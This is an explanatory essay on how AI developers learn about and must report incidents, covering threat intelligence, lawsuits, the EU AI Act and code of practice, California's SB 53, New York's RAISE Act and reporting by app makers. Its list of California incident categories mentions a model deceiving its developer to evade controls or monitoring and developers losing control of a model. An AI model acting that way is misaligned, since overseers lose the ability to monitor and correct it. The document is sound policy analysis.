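Developers can also share threat intelligence, meaning technical details of attacks, such as the internet addresses that an attacker uses. Anthropic already shares some with cloud companies and other AI developers. A company that receives an address can search its own logs for it, so threat intelligence is much more useful to a developer that hosts its model than to one that has only released weights. It also helps only against deliberate misuse, because developers wouldn't circulate the address of an ordinary user, such as a clerk who writes refund letters.

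In a lawsuit, a court can order a developer to search its records and hand them over. Families have sued chatbot companies over suicides, and British Columbia is suing OpenAI partly to learn more about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats. But a claimant has to know whom to sue, and lawsuits are slow. By the time a judge orders a search, the records may no longer exist unless someone has asked for them to be preserved.

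News stories reach developers faster, and they supply most of what is in the databases. A good reporter can do what one customer can't, such as collect 50 similar letters and persuade someone at the software firm to name the model. But editors choose unusual stories, so they are unlikely to cover wrongly refused refunds until there are hundreds.

Companies seldom disclose incidents publicly. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with securities filings and found that the companies involved had reported only 33 of them. But those filings are for investors, and one bad answer from a chatbot hardly matters to a company as large as Alphabet, so companies may have known about incidents they didn't report.

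### What developers must report

Several laws now require reports to governments. They differ in which companies they cover and how bad an incident has to be.

| Rules | Who reports to whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider, usually to a national authority | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
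| EU code of practice | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Much the same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after learning of the model's involvement |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
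| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | California's definition | 72 hours, from January 2027 |

Most of the first row is not in force yet. High-risk systems include those used to screen job applicants or run critical infrastructure. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the international law firm Orrick, says the obligations for many such systems now begin in December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules begin in August 2028. When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, its reports will go to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

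The code of practice matters more to model developers. It is voluntary, but it gives them a way to comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter said in a statement that they assumed those duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The statement appears in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026.

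Ordinary misuse by a customer can count as a reportable incident under the EU rules if the result is serious enough. The rules include harm that a model led to indirectly, so a developer might have to report an incident in which a customer used its model to shut down a hospital's network. A scam that costs someone £500 probably wouldn't qualify. Neither would the refund letters, unless, for example, the model was refusing people refunds because of their ethnicity, which could breach their fundamental rights.

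California's definition is much narrower. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

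SB 53 calls a risk "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people, so OpenAI would almost certainly not have had to report the attack under this law, even if ChatGPT had contributed to it. The fourth category, however, requires no actual harm, so California covers some near-misses that the EU's definition leaves out.

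An earlier version of New York's law had its own definition of a reportable incident, tied to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers replaced it with California's definition, so from January a developer covered by both laws must report the same incidents to both states, with a much shorter deadline in New York.

Other developers may learn little from these reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that the American laws don't require the reports to be made public, and that no one in the EU has to combine or publish the reports that different authorities receive. If one developer reports a dangerous flaw, another whose model has the same flaw may never hear about it.

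### Must a developer look for incidents?

These laws mainly require developers to tell governments what they already know. They improve a developer's own knowledge only if they also require the developer to look for incidents.

According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the EU's code, developers who sign it must watch news stories, research papers and incident databases, and give users, other companies and third parties a clear way to report incidents. Elsewhere the code suggests further methods, including anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, and checks of public forums, code repositories and known malware. A developer that followed this advice might have found the PromptLock ransomware or the ChatBIT paper.

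The code also tells developers to prepare for incidents in advance, because the relevant information may be scattered, lost or overwritten by the time they become aware of one.

SB 53 requires less. Its 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents, but the law lets them choose the method.

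Under both sets of rules, a developer that searches carefully will have more incidents to report than one that barely looks, so its model may seem more dangerous. Regulators could correct for this by asking how each company searched as well as what it found. They also can't assume that everyone will comply. The California report cites evidence that even mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions has had low compliance, even though doctors usually know which vaccine a patient received.

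### Should app makers report back?

The software firm is probably the first company in the chain that could connect the wrong refusals with a particular model. One proposal is therefore for app makers and companies that fine-tune models to report problems to the original developer. The EU's code encourages developers to make information-sharing agreements with such companies. The California report favours mandatory reports from developers combined with voluntary ones from users further down the chain, though these reports would go to the government.

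The AI Act already contains a limited duty of this kind. A company that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must first inform the provider, the company that supplied the finished system. If that system contains someone else's model, the model's developer may not hear about the incident.

App makers have three understandable objections.

One drawback of incident reporting is the staff time it takes. A small firm would have to investigate complaints and write them up, and the developer would have to read the reports. If 10,000 app makers each sent five reports a month, and each took ten minutes to read, the developer would need about 50 full-time staff. The California report recommends starting with a narrow list of reportable harms, partly because earlier systems that required too much reporting buried important reports among trivial ones. It also notes that a company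 has to write a report only when something goes wrong.

Liability is a harder problem. If the software firm writes to the developer that its app wrongly refused 1,600 refunds, the customers' lawyers would want the letter as evidence. The developer may not want the letter either, since it could no longer claim that it didn't know. The EU's code says that reporting a serious incident to the authorities is not an admission of wrongdoing, but *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the European law firm group act legal, cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. The provision also wouldn't necessarily protect a letter from one company to another. Aviation deals with this problem by keeping some reports confidential and giving people who report limited immunity from punishment, but AI companies have no general equivalent.

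Confidentiality is the third objection. The bills contain customers' names and addresses, and the supplier's contract may forbid the firm to share them. The firm may also be reluctant to tell the developer who its customers are, because many developers sell business products of their own. Pratt and Tanjaya add that without agreed responsibilities, companies tend to blame each other.

Much of this is manageable for technical faults. The firm could make up a bill that triggers the same misreading and send it with the model's version and a rough number of affected customers. The developer could reproduce the fault without seeing anyone's private information. If the firm had fine-tuned the model, it could first try the same bill on the original model. If the original reads the bill correctly, the firm's fine-tuning is the likelier cause, and the developer may not need a report.

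Voluntary reporting will probably tell developers about many more faults than cases of misuse. When a model misreads bills, the firm and the developer both want it fixed, and the California report suggests that reporting systems work best for risks like this, where everyone involved has an interest in reporting. But if a customer is using the firm's app to harass people, the firm could lose that customer by reporting it and face questions about why it didn't notice sooner.

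### What a developer can do with a report

The developer of a closed model can often check a report against its own records. If the software firm supplies its account name and the time of the request, the developer can look for the exchange, search for similar ones, and correct the model for every customer at once. With zero data retention, the developer may have no record of the exchange, so the report has to contain the evidence.

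The developer of an open-weight model has no such records, but it has the same weights as everyone who downloaded the original. If the firm sends the made-up bill and describes its settings and any changes it made to the model, the developer can run the model on it and see the same mistake. The developer can then publish a correction.

Reports about open-weight models may also be less likely to reach the developer, because several companies can stand between it and the harm. Li and colleagues found many incidents in which people had made fake sexual images of someone without their consent. Whenever the tool was known, it was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. The victim may be able to name the website that made the image, but is unlikely to know which model it used.

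A harm report will almost never reach the inventors of a published method. One classification scheme hosted by the AI Incident Database records the technology behind an incident, but in categories as broad as "transformer neural network", which describes nearly every current language model. Someone who received a wrong refusal letter would not think to blame GRPO, and GRPO would rarely be at fault. Inventors are more likely to hear about flaws from other researchers, as with GRPO's length bias.
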